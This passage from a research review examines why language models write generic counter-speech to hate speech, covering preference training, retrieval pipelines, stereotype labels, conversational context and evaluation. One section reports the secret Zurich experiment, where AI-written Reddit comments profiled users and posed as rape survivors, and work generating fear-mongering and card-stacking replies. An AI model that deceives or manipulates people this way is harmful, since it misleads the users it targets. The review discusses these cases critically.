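This formula can turn a mild preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a courteous general reply and a sharp counterexample start out equally probable, and 60% of raters prefer the general reply. The usual way of converting choices into rewards gives the general reply an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the general reply becomes about 58 times as probable as the counterexample, so the model gives it 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that majority preferences are exaggerated in this way, and attributes the effect to the KL penalty.

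The raters may add a second push. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators prefer answers that an untuned model finds likely even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the reward includes a bonus of α log old p(r|c) for familiarity, the formula becomes:

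new p(r|c) ∝ old p(r|c)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(c, r) / β)

For example, a model might have eight replies of equal quality to choose from, a general one with a probability of 0.30 and seven specific ones with 0.10 each. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives the general reply a weight of 0.027 and each specific one 0.001, so the general reply's share rises from 30% to 79%.

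Experiments on other kinds of text confirm that models lose variety after pre-training, but their results differ on when. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks with 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The developers of this open model had released a version from every training stage. In the ordinary chat version, fine-tuning on example answers removed 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, preference training another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In the version trained to reason step by step, fine-tuning removed 62% and preference training only 4%.

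When the reasoning version wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The chat models' generic replies show the same pattern.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the convergence occurs before preference training, and they trace it to pre-training. They fine-tuned a base Llama 3.1 model on about 980 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. By analogy, a few unusual rebuttals in the training data might not displace a familiar appeal for respect.

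*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes the largest loss of variety in story writing to the first stage. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. A good explanation for such disagreements, from Karouzos and colleagues, is that the stage responsible depends on the training data. Narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than they should be.

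None of these experiments used counter-speech, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference also has a gap, because most of the experiments compare several answers to one prompt, whereas a generic reply is one that fits many different posts. For example, a model could answer a post with the same specific rebuttal 16 times, which would show no variety even though the reply was not generic.

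The counter-speech studies provide some indirect support. In Song's comparison, Llama 2 was somewhat more specific when fine-tuned on human replies than when prompted, so the model could be more specific than its prompted replies were. The fine-tuning data included replies from the same sources as the human replies in the test, which may have helped. It is harder to establish that raters prefer vague replies. When Lin and colleagues asked evaluators to imagine that they had written the offensive comment, 77.4% found GPT-4's reply more convincing than the human one, but many of the human replies were hostile. The workers in Mun's study chose between civil answers and put general denunciation last, so people may prefer polite, vague replies mainly when the alternative is rude.

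### Missing information

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, attribute one-size-fits-all replies to the fact that most systems receive only the toxic message. For example, one comment in Lin's collection complains about "idiots in California who don't/won't believe this", and a reader needs the headline, about the spread of a COVID-19 variant, to know what "this" means.

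When a post has several possible meanings, a generic reply is safer. Suppose a specific reply gets a rating of 5 if it answers the right claim and 1 if it answers the wrong one, while a generic reply always gets 3. The specific reply has the higher expected rating only if the model has a better than even chance of identifying the claim. With three equally likely meanings, its expected rating is (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.3.

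Lin and colleagues tried adding the headline to the prompt. In a separate test, they named the kind of reply they wanted and added examples of human replies to other comments. These are the scores for variety in meaning, where the human replies scored 0.90:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Comment and headline | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
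| Comment, kind of reply and human examples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The headline helped a little. For the three GPT models, the examples helped much more, although they contained no information about the new comment. At least for GPT-3.5, this gain came from the examples themselves rather than from naming the kind of reply, since it scored 0.67 with the kind alone and 0.78 once it had three examples. Much of the sameness therefore seems to come from a default style that examples can change. The examples also raised GPT-4's toxicity score from 0.039 to 0.058 and made a classifier less confident that its replies were counter-speech, perhaps because some of the human examples were hostile.

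More varied replies aren't necessarily more specific, and a headline doesn't supply a rebuttal. One comment under an article about Jimmy Carter's modest house claimed that China and Ukraine had wired millions to Joe Biden's family. Lin and colleagues present the model's reply as an example of what background and examples can achieve. The reply is an appeal for common ground that includes the words "we are all Americans at the end of the day." The model was given the claim but did not address it, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

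### Instructions to be polite and brief

The Mistral experiment is the best evidence that instructions can make replies vaguer, because the only change was the addition of a safety prompt with an instruction to be positive. But chat models also write vague replies without such an instruction. Lin's default prompt gave no instructions about tone, and the replies were still largely appeals for respect.

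The evidence that brevity causes general replies is weaker. A two-sentence limit could leave little room for an argument if the model uses the first sentence for condemnation. But in Lin's study, GPT-4's replies averaged 46 words, while the more varied human replies averaged only 19. Bonaldi and colleagues applied their two-sentence limit in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between the conditions, and the model sometimes exceeded it. A proper test would vary only the length limit, which none of these studies did.

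Instructions can also lead a model to address the claim itself, as the words "Debunk the claim" may have done for the larger Llama in Muhammad's test. In the Mistral experiment, telling the model to attack the implied stereotype while keeping the safety prompt raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.27. This was about two thirds of the gain from removing the safety prompt.

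## 2025 to 2026: adding evidence and the stereotype to the prompt

In 2025 and 2026, researchers put more than instructions into the prompt. Most added facts from documents or the web, which earlier systems had needed special training to use. One team added a description of the stereotype.

### A retrieval pipeline step by step

Damo, Cabrio and Villata built the system in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* around official documents. They searched the United Nations' digital library, the European Union's law database and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights for keywords such as "Islamophobia" and "asylum seekers". This gave them 32,792 documents from 2000 to 2025, which they split into 3.17 million paragraphs of at most 150 tokens. The system answers a post in six steps:

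1. It uses the hateful post itself as the search query.
2. A search program compares the post with every paragraph. The researchers tried BM25, which matches words, and two programs that compare vectors, Sentence-BERT and BGE-M3.
3. The system ranks the paragraphs by similarity to the post and keeps the top three.
4. A language model summarises each of them in two sentences.
5. The prompt presents the summaries as evidence that the model "MUST" use, and asks for a respectful, persuasive reply of at most two sentences.
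6. The model writes the reply. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Command-R 7B.

None of these steps depends on what a good reply would need, whereas the 2021 system of Chung and colleagues predicted key phrases for the reply before it searched. The summarising model doesn't receive the post, so it could easily leave out the one detail that would answer it.

One post in the test data claims that Jews must control Hollywood because they can get films banned and directors censured. Without evidence in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini praised the "rich tapestry of talent in Hollywood". With evidence, it compared the claim to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and ended with a call for equal rights. The comparison explains where the stereotype comes from but doesn't address the point about banned films. The reply in Multi-target CONAN addresses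 it by saying that the industry's ultra-rich have this power whether or not they are Jewish.

### More facts, but hardly more relevance

Twenty-six volunteers rated nine replies to each of ten posts on a scale of 1 to 3. They also marked the replies they considered effective and chose the best one for each post. Each cell shows the result without evidence, then the result with evidence found using BGE-M3.

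| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Judged effective | Times chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.72 → 2.66 | 2.14 → 2.50 | 66% → 76% | 33 → 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.60 → 2.68 | 1.89 → 2.41 | 57% → 73% | 14 → 71 |
| Command-R 7B | 2.63 → 2.75 | 1.85 → 2.25 | 46% → 66% | 7 → 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.58 → 2.60 | 1.77 → 2.16 | 42% → 60% | 11 → 24 |

People clearly preferred the replies with evidence. The paper concludes that evidence also makes replies less generic, but the ratings give this little support. Relevance is the closest measure to specificity here, because a reply that would suit any hateful post gets a 1. It rose by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.42 for factuality. The relevance scores were already near the top of the scale, which may hide some improvement. But on 80 posts, two LLM judges' scores on a five-point scale also rose only modestly for specificity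 (from 4.51 to 4.79) and barely for persuasiveness (from 4.73 to 4.75).

The printed guidelines swap the scoring levels for factuality and cogency, so some volunteers may have counted arguments instead of facts when they rated factuality.

Evidence seemed to matter more to people from the attacked groups. They judged 43% of the replies effective without evidence and 68% with it, compared with 53% and 71% for the other volunteers. The comparison is rough because volunteers counted as targets if they belonged to any one of the attacked groups, including women, who made up half of all volunteers. The paper is also inconsistent about the quality ratings, since the main text says the attacked groups gave lower scores than the others, but the detailed results say they gave higher ones.

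The models did not always stick to the evidence. A classifier estimated whether the retrieved text supported each reply, contradicted it or did neither. For GPT-4o-mini with BGE-M3, the average probabilities were 31% for support, 4% for contradiction and 65% for neither. "Neither" includes harmless opinions and appeals as well as invented facts, so the low figure for contradiction doesn't mean the replies were accurate.

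### Searching the web

Official documents are authoritative, but they cover some groups far better than others. The search of the UN library found 8,040 documents for women and 164 for LGBT+ people. Wilk and colleagues (2025) drew on broader sources in *Fact-based Counter Narrative Generation to Combat Hate Speech*. According to *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, their system gives GPT-4o articles from a large news collection and recent pages from a web search service.

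Damo and colleagues had an LLM judge compare 1,697 of these replies with their own, written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The judge preferred theirs in 57% of cases overall, and in exactly half of the cases about Jews. The lead is narrow, and the judge's instructions favoured replies of about two sentences, the length set in Damo's prompt. The two systems also differ in their models and search methods, so little can be concluded about whether official documents are better than news.

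Neither system asks whether a post needs facts at all. A false statistic does, but a post that compares people to animals makes no claim that a document could disprove. Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, therefore classify the post before they search. Their system, FIRE, appeared in August 2026. It uses two "agents", which are copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different jobs:

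1. An encoder finds similar posts in a memory of about 3,900 annotated examples. Each example belongs to one of five categories: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanising language or non-factual abuse.
2. The first agent, the analyst, uses these examples to name the post's target group and category, explain its reasoning and write a search query.
3. If the category is misinformation, stereotype or conspiracy, the system searches the web. Otherwise it skips this step.
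4. The second agent writes the reply from the post, the analysis, the examples and any evidence.

Nath and colleagues trained only the encoder, which learns to place posts of the same category close together. It predicts the category whose closest examples are most similar to the new post. The system then calculates "purity", the share of the nearest examples overall that belong to that category. If three of the five nearest do, purity is 0.6. When purity is below a threshold, the analyst receives examples from the two most likely categories and must choose between them.

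FIRE scored 0.969 for factuality, and the best of the other systems, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters, scored 0.810. (The abstract gives the improvement as about 12%, but 0.969 is 20% higher than 0.810.) The test favours FIRE because a classifier checked whether reference evidence supported each reply, and the systems without retrieval received no evidence. They could lose points for a true fact that the reference evidence did not include.

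Removing parts of FIRE itself is more informative. Its factuality score fell to 0.832 without web search and to 0.62 without the analyst. Working out what the post claims may therefore matter more than the search. However, the analyst also writes the search query, so removing it could make the search worse too.

Thirty annotators compared FIRE's replies with those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and preferred FIRE's for relevance 86% of the time. One post in the paper says that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. Llama's reply that "integration varies across countries" partly concedes the claim. FIRE's reply cites Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. This is a good choice of fact because one example refutes a claim about all Muslims, but the statement that Khan "has integrated" is odd because he was born in London. The rest of the reply returns to mutual respect and the benefits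 of diversity.

### Five sentences in four languages

In January 2025, a workshop on multilingual counter-speech held a shared task, a competition in which every team works with the same data. Teams did not have to search for background knowledge, because the organisers supplied five background sentences with each of the 596 posts, along with a human reply that used at least one of them. The data was in English, Italian, Spanish and Basque. Teams had 396 posts per language for training, and the organisers tested their systems on another 100.

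*TrenTeam at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Russo, 2025) describes the entries that came closest to the human replies in wording and meaning. Russo fine-tuned two models. The first, a re-ranker, scored how well each sentence would answer the post. The second, Llama-eus-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, wrote a reply from the two best sentences.

Russo measured the re-ranker by its average precision. For example, if the human writer used two of the five sentences and the re-ranker puts them first and third, the writer used one out of one sentence up to first place and two out of three up to third. The average precision is then (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. Fine-tuning raised the mean over all posts in the development set from 0.67 to 0.76.

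| Average over four languages | Best two sentences | All five sentences | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 46.7 | 45.5 | 100 |
| BLEU | 38.3 | 34.9 | 100 |
| Score from an LLM judge | 1,123 | 951 | 1,135 |

The model did better with two well-chosen sentences than with all five. Russo did not test it without any supplied sentences, so these results can't show whether the knowledge helped. The fine-tuned model's replies overlapped heavily with the human replies because the human writers had copied long stretches of the supplied sentences, and the model learned to do the same.

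Different entries led on different measures. In English, Russo's best entry had a ROUGE-L of 53.9 and a judge's score of 1,146. Lyu and colleagues' entry, a tournament method, scored nearly twice as high with the judge but about 20 points lower on ROUGE-L.

The supplied knowledge was often poor. One post says that women should stay at home and that raising children should be their only job. These are the five sentences, slightly shortened:

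- Fifty years ago, women working full-time earned 59 cents for every dollar that men made.
- Close to 60% of women said that working online gave them more time at home with their families.
- Women who work without needing to would prefer part-time (41%) to full-time employment (17%).
- Who would have thought that only 17% of the US Congress would be women?
- Only 80 different women were cited, with Lady Gaga and Angela Merkel mentioned four times each.

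The last sentence has nothing to do with the post, and the figure for Congress was years out of date. The re-ranker excluded both and chose the first and third sentences for the English reply. The model copied them and added that women "should be free to choose their own job". Only this addition answers the post. The old pay gap doesn't bear on whether women should work, and the preference for part-time work could support the post's author. The Basque reply began by repeating the post as a question. A search for text about women and work can find all of these sentences, but similarity to a post doesn't show which side a fact supports.

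### Describing the stereotype

*Deconstructing Stereotypes*, by Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, takes 496 posts per language from the shared task's data in English, Spanish and Italian, but doesn't use the supplied sentences. It tests whether models write better replies when the prompt describes the stereotype behind the post. The researchers compared four prompts:

- **A** contains only the post.
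- **B** adds the implied stereotype as a short sentence, such as "women shouldn't work". A fine-tuned model wrote these sentences, and two people checked and corrected them.
- **C** adds labels instead of the sentence.
- **D** adds both.

One label gives the scope of the generalisation. A *universal* claim allows no exceptions, a *majority* claim is about most members of a group or the group in general, and an *essentialist* claim treats the trait as fixed or inborn. A second label gives one of six kinds of trait: intellectual inferiority, moral or criminal threat, economic drain, biological or physical discredit, threat to a culture's existence, and cultural backwardness. A third label marks the stereotype as explicit or implicit.

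Scope could matter because different generalisations need different answers. A single counterexample, such as Sadiq Khan, refutes a universal claim about Muslims but not a claim about most Muslims, which needs figures. An essentialist claim needs another explanation of the supposed trait. The prompt contains none of this guidance, so the model has to infer it from the label.

Three native speakers per language rated replies to 25 posts on a scale of 1 to 5 and voted for the best reply to each post. All the replies came from Ministral 8B, the strongest model in the automatic tests.

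| | A: post | B: with sentence | C: with labels | D: with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: factuality | 2.81 | 2.37 | 4.08 | 4.39 |
| English: specificity | 4.31 | 3.96 | 4.87 | 4.83 |
| English: votes | 6 | 2 | 25 | 42 |
| Spanish: factuality | 2.69 | 2.84 | 3.72 | 3.64 |
| Spanish: specificity | 3.03 | 3.11 | 4.31 | 4.12 |
| Spanish: votes | 3 | 8 | 31 | 33 |
| Italian: factuality | 2.45 | 2.35 | 3.47 | 4.29 |
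| Italian: specificity | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.87 |
| Italian: votes | 2 | 0 | 15 | 58 |

The labels raised specificity in all three languages, by more than a point in Spanish. The sentence alone did not help consistently, and in English and Italian it made the replies slightly worse. Perhaps it mostly repeated what the model could already infer from the post.

Automatic tests with five models gave similar results. LLM judges gave C and D higher overall scores than A and B for every combination of model and language, by about half a point on average. C and D also scored higher on posts with an implicit stereotype. Another classifier estimated whether each reply contradicted its post. For Llama in English, the score rose from 0.153 with A to 0.179 with B, 0.387 with C and 0.494 with D. Ministral had less room to improve with the labels because it already scored 0.516 with A, but its score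 fell to 0.236 with B.

### One post through the four prompts

The published examples are less reassuring than the averages. One post reads "I cannot stand women complaining about work discrimination" and adds that women have been "legalised to work". In the data, its implied stereotype is "women shouldn't work" and its labels are "implicit", "majority" and "economic drain".

The post argues that women have nothing to complain about now that the law lets them work. With prompt A, Ministral answered this argument directly, writing in English that legal rights "alone do not erase systemic barriers" and listing wage gaps, unequal promotions and harassment.

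The reply to prompt D opens by rejecting the idea that women "shouldn't" work. It argues that women's employment helps economies grow, points to Sweden and Norway, and denies that working women are a drain. But the post's author takes women's right to work for granted and objects only to their complaints, so most of the reply answers a claim the author never made. The LLM judges still gave it 5.00 for specificity, compared with 4.33 for the reply to prompt A.

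The supplied sentence is the likely cause. B contained the same sentence and its reply stayed on discrimination, but that prompt had no label about economic drain to build on. C had the labels but not the sentence, and its reply also stayed on the subject, with points about pay, childcare and biased hiring. A wrong description of the stereotype can therefore lead to a reply that looks more specific but is off-topic.

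The reply to D is also about 230 words long, compared with 54 for the reply to A. Few people would read 230 words under a two-sentence post. The prompts set no word limit, and a longer reply has room for more of the facts and arguments that raise factuality and cogency ratings, so some of the advantage of C and D may come from length alone.

"Factuality" here mainly means the number of specific facts, and with no retrieval the model had to supply them from its training. In Italian, its reply to prompt A put the country's pay gap at 12% for the same role, while its reply to C put it at 16% on average and cited the national statistics office. The two figures might measure different things, but the study doesn't report a check of either. In reply to a post about abortion, the model gave an odd statistic, writing that studies show more than 90% of abortions in the United States involve women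 with no criminal history.

The results may also not carry over to a working system. Twenty-five posts per language is a small sample, and the English raters agreed only weakly on specificity (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and a much larger one might identify the stereotype without help. Three people labelled each post, whereas an automatic system would have to predict the labels. FIRE predicts its own categories, and it succeeded for 70% of posts on its strictest test, which also requires the reply to use the matching strategy.

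The study also did not test wrong or shuffled stereotype labels. If these worked nearly as well as correct ones, the benefit would come from prompting the model to analyse the post, and nobody would need to annotate stereotypes.

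## 2023 to 2026: adding the conversation and its author to the input

A model needs the rest of the conversation to answer the Reddit comment "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha", because nothing else shows who "that idiot" is. Facts about a group or a description of a stereotype cannot help.

From 2023, researchers tried giving models more of the context around a post. This changes p(r|c) to p(r|c, t, u), where *t* is the thread and *u* is whatever the system knows about the user who wrote the post. The argument for including *u* is that a teenager repeating a joke and a committed activist might post the same sentence, and an answer that persuades one may not persuade the other.

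*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) describes how Doğanç and Markov (2023) tailored replies to the age and gender of hateful users. In the early CONAN test, Chung and colleagues asked raters which replies they would send, and the raters said they would use more of those written by someone of their own gender. Chung and colleagues did not ask which replies would convince the raters, so the result supports matching a draft to the operator who will post it more than matching it to the hateful author.

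*Beyond Generic Responses*, by Chang, Dementieva and Fraser, instead adds special tokens for the attacked group to the model's vocabulary. They report much more relevant replies, as judged by automatic measures and LLMs, and their method needs no information about the author.

### Profiling, manipulation and unequal treatment

A secret experiment on Reddit shows why tailoring replies to the author worries people. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum covers opinions of all kinds, so the experiment tested persuasion rather than counter-speech. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that for some posts a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location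 and politics.

Replies that used these guesses earned a delta 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for replies written from the post alone. If each of the three versions tested answered about a third of the 478 posts, that is a difference of about two posts, so the profiling had hardly any measurable effect.

A researcher checked every comment before it was posted, but some of the accounts claimed to be rape survivors or Black opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team later abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

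Comment histories can also reveal a person's identity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that re-identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, which would take a human investigator hours. A platform that collected histories to answer hate speech could use the same data to identify pseudonymous users.

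Counter-speech can become manipulative, because the most persuasive reply may not be the most honest one. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, generated replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, using 13 rhetorical techniques in ten styles. In comparisons by five students, fear mongering in an empathic style was best for arousing emotion, and card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) in a metaphorical style was best for getting a reply shared. The researchers then refined their replies using 18 simulated readers, each modelled on the posts of a real pro-Russian user of X. Under NGO guidelines, operators should use credible evidence, which is hard to reconcile with fear mongering and card stacking.

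Tailoring may also lead to unequal treatment. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may vary their tone and expressed certainty based on demographic cues, even when the facts stay the same. If two people post the same insult, one could then get a patient explanation and the other a cold warning. Cima and colleagues (2026) recommend human review, limits on profiling, openness about the use of AI, and a way for users to opt out.

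### Giving the model a persona

Developers can avoid most of these problems by describing the writer of the reply instead of its reader. Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to act as an NGO worker and one that also asked for compassion. They used posts from Multi-target CONAN and 2,000 tweets about women or immigrants. These are the average lengths, in words, of the replies to the Multi-target CONAN posts, where human replies average 25:

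| Model | Plain prompt | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 89 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 106 | 122 |
| Command-R 7B | 65 | 93 | 98 |

Prompting a model to respond as an NGO worker made its replies less like an NGO worker's. The human replies needed about nine years of schooling to read, while most of the generated ones needed a college education. The compassionate replies were the longest but the easiest to read.

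Asking for compassion also lowered the share of Command-R's replies that a classifier labelled hateful, from 5.6% to 2.2%. Many of the flagged replies were false alarms that quoted the post to reject it, but some were real failures. For example, when a tweet contained a sexist slur, Command-R sometimes answered as if it were the victim.

The NGO persona made caring the dominant emotion in the replies. Curiosity was common only in the human experts' replies, which fits Lin's finding that GPT-4 asks fewer questions than people do. Ngueajio and colleagues did not measure specificity, but there is little reason to expect a persona to make arguments more specific, because it adds no information about the post.

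### Thirty-six versions of one model

Cima and colleagues published the largest test of context in July 2026. They used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 128 comments from five Reddit forums about US politics. Every comment scored at least 0.5 on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Each comment had earlier messages above it, and its author had written at least 20 other comments.

"Toxic" is broader than "hateful". Most of these comments are obscene or insulting, and some attack no group at all. The prompt nevertheless told the model that it was a forum moderator who had come across hate speech, and asked for a brief, respectful response. The researchers combined six possible additions:

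| Addition | How the model received it |
|---|---|
| Pairs from Multi-target CONAN | Fine-tuning |
| 2,974 pairs from Qian's Reddit corpus | Fine-tuning |
| About 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from the five forums | Fine-tuning |
| Up to two preceding messages | Prompt |
| Ten earlier comments by the author | Prompt |
| A summary of the author's style and interests, from 20 comments | Prompt |

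The model was instructed not to infer age, gender or other personal details when writing the summary, whereas the Zurich profiles included such inferences. But ten raw comments may well contain these details.

The combinations gave 36 versions, too many for people to rate, so Cima and colleagues ranked them with automatic measures. They chose six, the best and worst from each of three groups: versions adapted only to the conversation or community, only to the author, or to both. They added the unmodified model, given only the comment, as a baseline, and took the 20 most typical replies from each of the seven.

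On Mechanical Turk, 2,444 people rated replies after seeing only the toxic comment. Another 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the author. Both groups rated the replies' relevance, adequacy as counter-speech, truthfulness and artificiality on five-point scales. They also judged whether each reply would persuade the author to return civilly and make the whole conversation more civil.

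### What the raters preferred

Among raters who saw only the comment, the unmodified model did best when its prompt included both the preceding messages and the author's history. These raters found its replies significantly more adequate, and more likely to persuade the author, than the baseline's. Adding only the preceding messages made no significant difference.

The results were somewhat different for raters who saw the context. They scored the version with only the preceding messages significantly higher for persuading the author, but most other differences among the three unmodified versions were not significant. However, they judged the replies that used both thread and history to be markedly more personalised "as opposed to being generic", the study's closest measure of specificity. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that asking this question may have revealed the hypothesis.

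The benefit of context therefore seems real but small. Agreement between individual raters averaged 0.004, barely above chance, and the study needed thousands of raters to detect small differences in the average ratings. The replies generated with thread and history were also longer than the baseline's (74 tokens against 56), which may have improved their ratings.

The published examples are not very specific either. One comment called the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic" that condones slavery. Given the thread and the author's history, the model replied that "all beliefs and opinions deserve respect and kindness" and invited the author to a constructive dialogue. The reply mentions religion but does not address the claim about slavery. Another example is the comment about "that idiot". Given the preceding messages, the model replied that the comment's author may have forgotten about Saskatchewan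 and should not insult its residents. The mention of Saskatchewan must have come from the thread, but the comment insulted one person, not a whole province.

### What fine-tuning did to the replies

The other four versions all included fine-tuning. Both groups of raters scored them below the baseline on nearly everything except artificiality, where some seemed more human. To find out why, Cima and colleagues checked the replies to all 128 comments for three faults. A reply is *toxic* if Perspective scores it above 0.5. It is *degenerate* if it has fewer than ten tokens, breaks off, or copies at least eight words in a row from the comment. It is *unframed* if it has none of three marks of an intervention: an instruction addressed to "you", an appeal to norms, or an imperative at the start.

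| Fine-tuning | Added to the prompt | Unframed | Toxic | Degenerate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 56 |
| None | Thread | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Thread and history | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 74 |
| Qian's corpus | History | 35.9% | 5.5% | 27.3% | 12 |
| Multi-target CONAN and Qian's corpus | History | 65.6% | 3.1% | 19.5% | 14 |
| Multi-target CONAN and forum comments | Nothing | 80.5% | 13.3% | 26.6% | 19 |
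| Multi-target CONAN and forum comments | Thread and history | 90.6% | 8.6% | 40.6% | 17 |

The raters saw only the most typical replies, which included none of the toxic ones, so their ratings probably understate the damage.

In 2024, Cima and colleagues suspected that the model struggled to combine so much information, and expected larger models to do better. Their later analysis contradicts this explanation. The unmodified model and the model fine-tuned on Multi-target CONAN and forum comments received the same comment, thread and history. For 116 of the 128 comments, only the fine-tuned model's reply was unframed, and the reverse never happened. Fine-tuning on Multi-target CONAN alone, with nothing added to the prompt, made 82.8% of replies unframed. Extra input can still cause other faults, as the author summaries led to truncated replies from the unmodified model more than half the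 time.

**Imitation of toxic text.** The model might have picked up abuse from the forum comments, 19.4% of which were toxic, or from the author's history. The forum comments probably contributed, since fine-tuning on them multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. The histories did not, since among the versions fine-tuned on forum comments, 9.9% of replies were toxic without the author's history and 7.6% with it. Imitating abuse also can't explain the most common fault, because with Multi-target CONAN alone, most replies were unframed but only 0.8% were toxic.

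Cima and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the model learned a different register. Replies in Multi-target CONAN usually argue against a claim without telling its author how to behave, and fine-tuning on them multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3. Fine-tuning on the forum comments, which are ordinary conversation, roughly doubled the odds again. Qian's corpus had no significant effect in the same analysis, which makes sense because a model that imitates its crowd-written rebukes still sounds like a moderator.

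This explanation fits best because it accounts for the different effects of the three corpora and for why replies were rated more human but less adequate. With fine-tuning, the share of replies that appealed to norms fell from 96% to 20%, and the average length fell from 5.6 sentences to 1.4. Shortness alone doesn't explain the change, since 82% of the fine-tuned replies with at least 30 tokens were still unframed.

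However, an unframed reply isn't necessarily bad counter-speech. "Please do not use such language" would pass the test, while "Overall, migrants pay more into public finances than they draw out" would fail it. Such a measure favours the generic replies that other researchers have tried for years to avoid. The fine-tuned model's reply was even justified in one case, where a comment rejected "forgive and forget healing bullshit" after a change of government and the model answered, "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful."

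The raters preferred replies with a moderator's tone and gave unframed ones lower scores for adequacy, but this mostly reflects differences between versions. Across the seven versions, the use of imperatives had a correlation of 0.93 with adequacy, although seven is very few for a correlation. Among replies from the same version, no feature of register had a correlation above 0.20. Register can therefore explain why raters preferred some versions to others, but not their preferences among replies from the same version.

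The fine-tuning may also have gone badly. Up to 40.6% of the replies were degenerate, including "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'". The paper gives the size of Multi-target CONAN as 500 pairs, a tenth of its real size, so the model may have trained on only a small part of it. GPT-2, a much smaller model, had produced mostly usable replies after fine-tuning on the same corpus. But GPT-2 was tested on posts that resembled its training posts, whereas many of the Reddit comments contain no claim about a group that a model could rebut.

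The Zurich experiment offers some support for Cima's advice to put context in the prompt instead of training the model on it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas persuaded 9.0% of authors, about half the rate of the models without fine-tuning. But the comparison replies came from a mixture of three models, so fine-tuning wasn't the only difference.

### Automatic measures preferred the worse replies

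The automatic ranking placed the version with the most unframed replies among the best of the 36. It placed the unmodified model last among the versions that used both thread and history, although raters preferred that version to the baseline.

Seven versions form 21 pairs. The two groups of raters put 17 of these pairs in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, a rank correlation of 0.62. The automatic measures put 6 pairs in the same order as the raters who saw the context and 15 in the opposite order, a correlation of −0.43. Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore in these measures lowered the correlation to −0.71.

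The definitions of the measures explain much of this. "Lexical personalisation" is the overlap between a reply and the author's own earlier comments, so a reply scores higher if it sounds like the person who wrote the abuse. "Adaptation" is how far a reply differs from the baseline's, so any change raises the score, even one that makes the reply worse. The short fine-tuned replies also scored well for readability.

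Cima and colleagues ran all 36 versions again with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but scored those replies only with the automatic measures, which had failed to predict what people preferred. So it remains unknown whether raters would prefer the same additions with Qwen3, let alone with the far stronger models of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a better model might use a thread more accurately than Llama 2 did in the reply about Saskatchewan.

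The raters also had to guess how someone else would react, and none of the 128 authors received a reply. In a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, replies adapted to the hateful post made its author's later posts more toxic.

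## 2019 to 2026: how the quality of replies has been measured

Until about 2023, researchers mostly scored generated counter-speech by comparing it with a human reply to the same post, and had people rate a small sample. Since then, they have increasingly used language models as judges. Both methods can give a high score to a reply that doesn't answer the post.

### Why comparison with a reference fails

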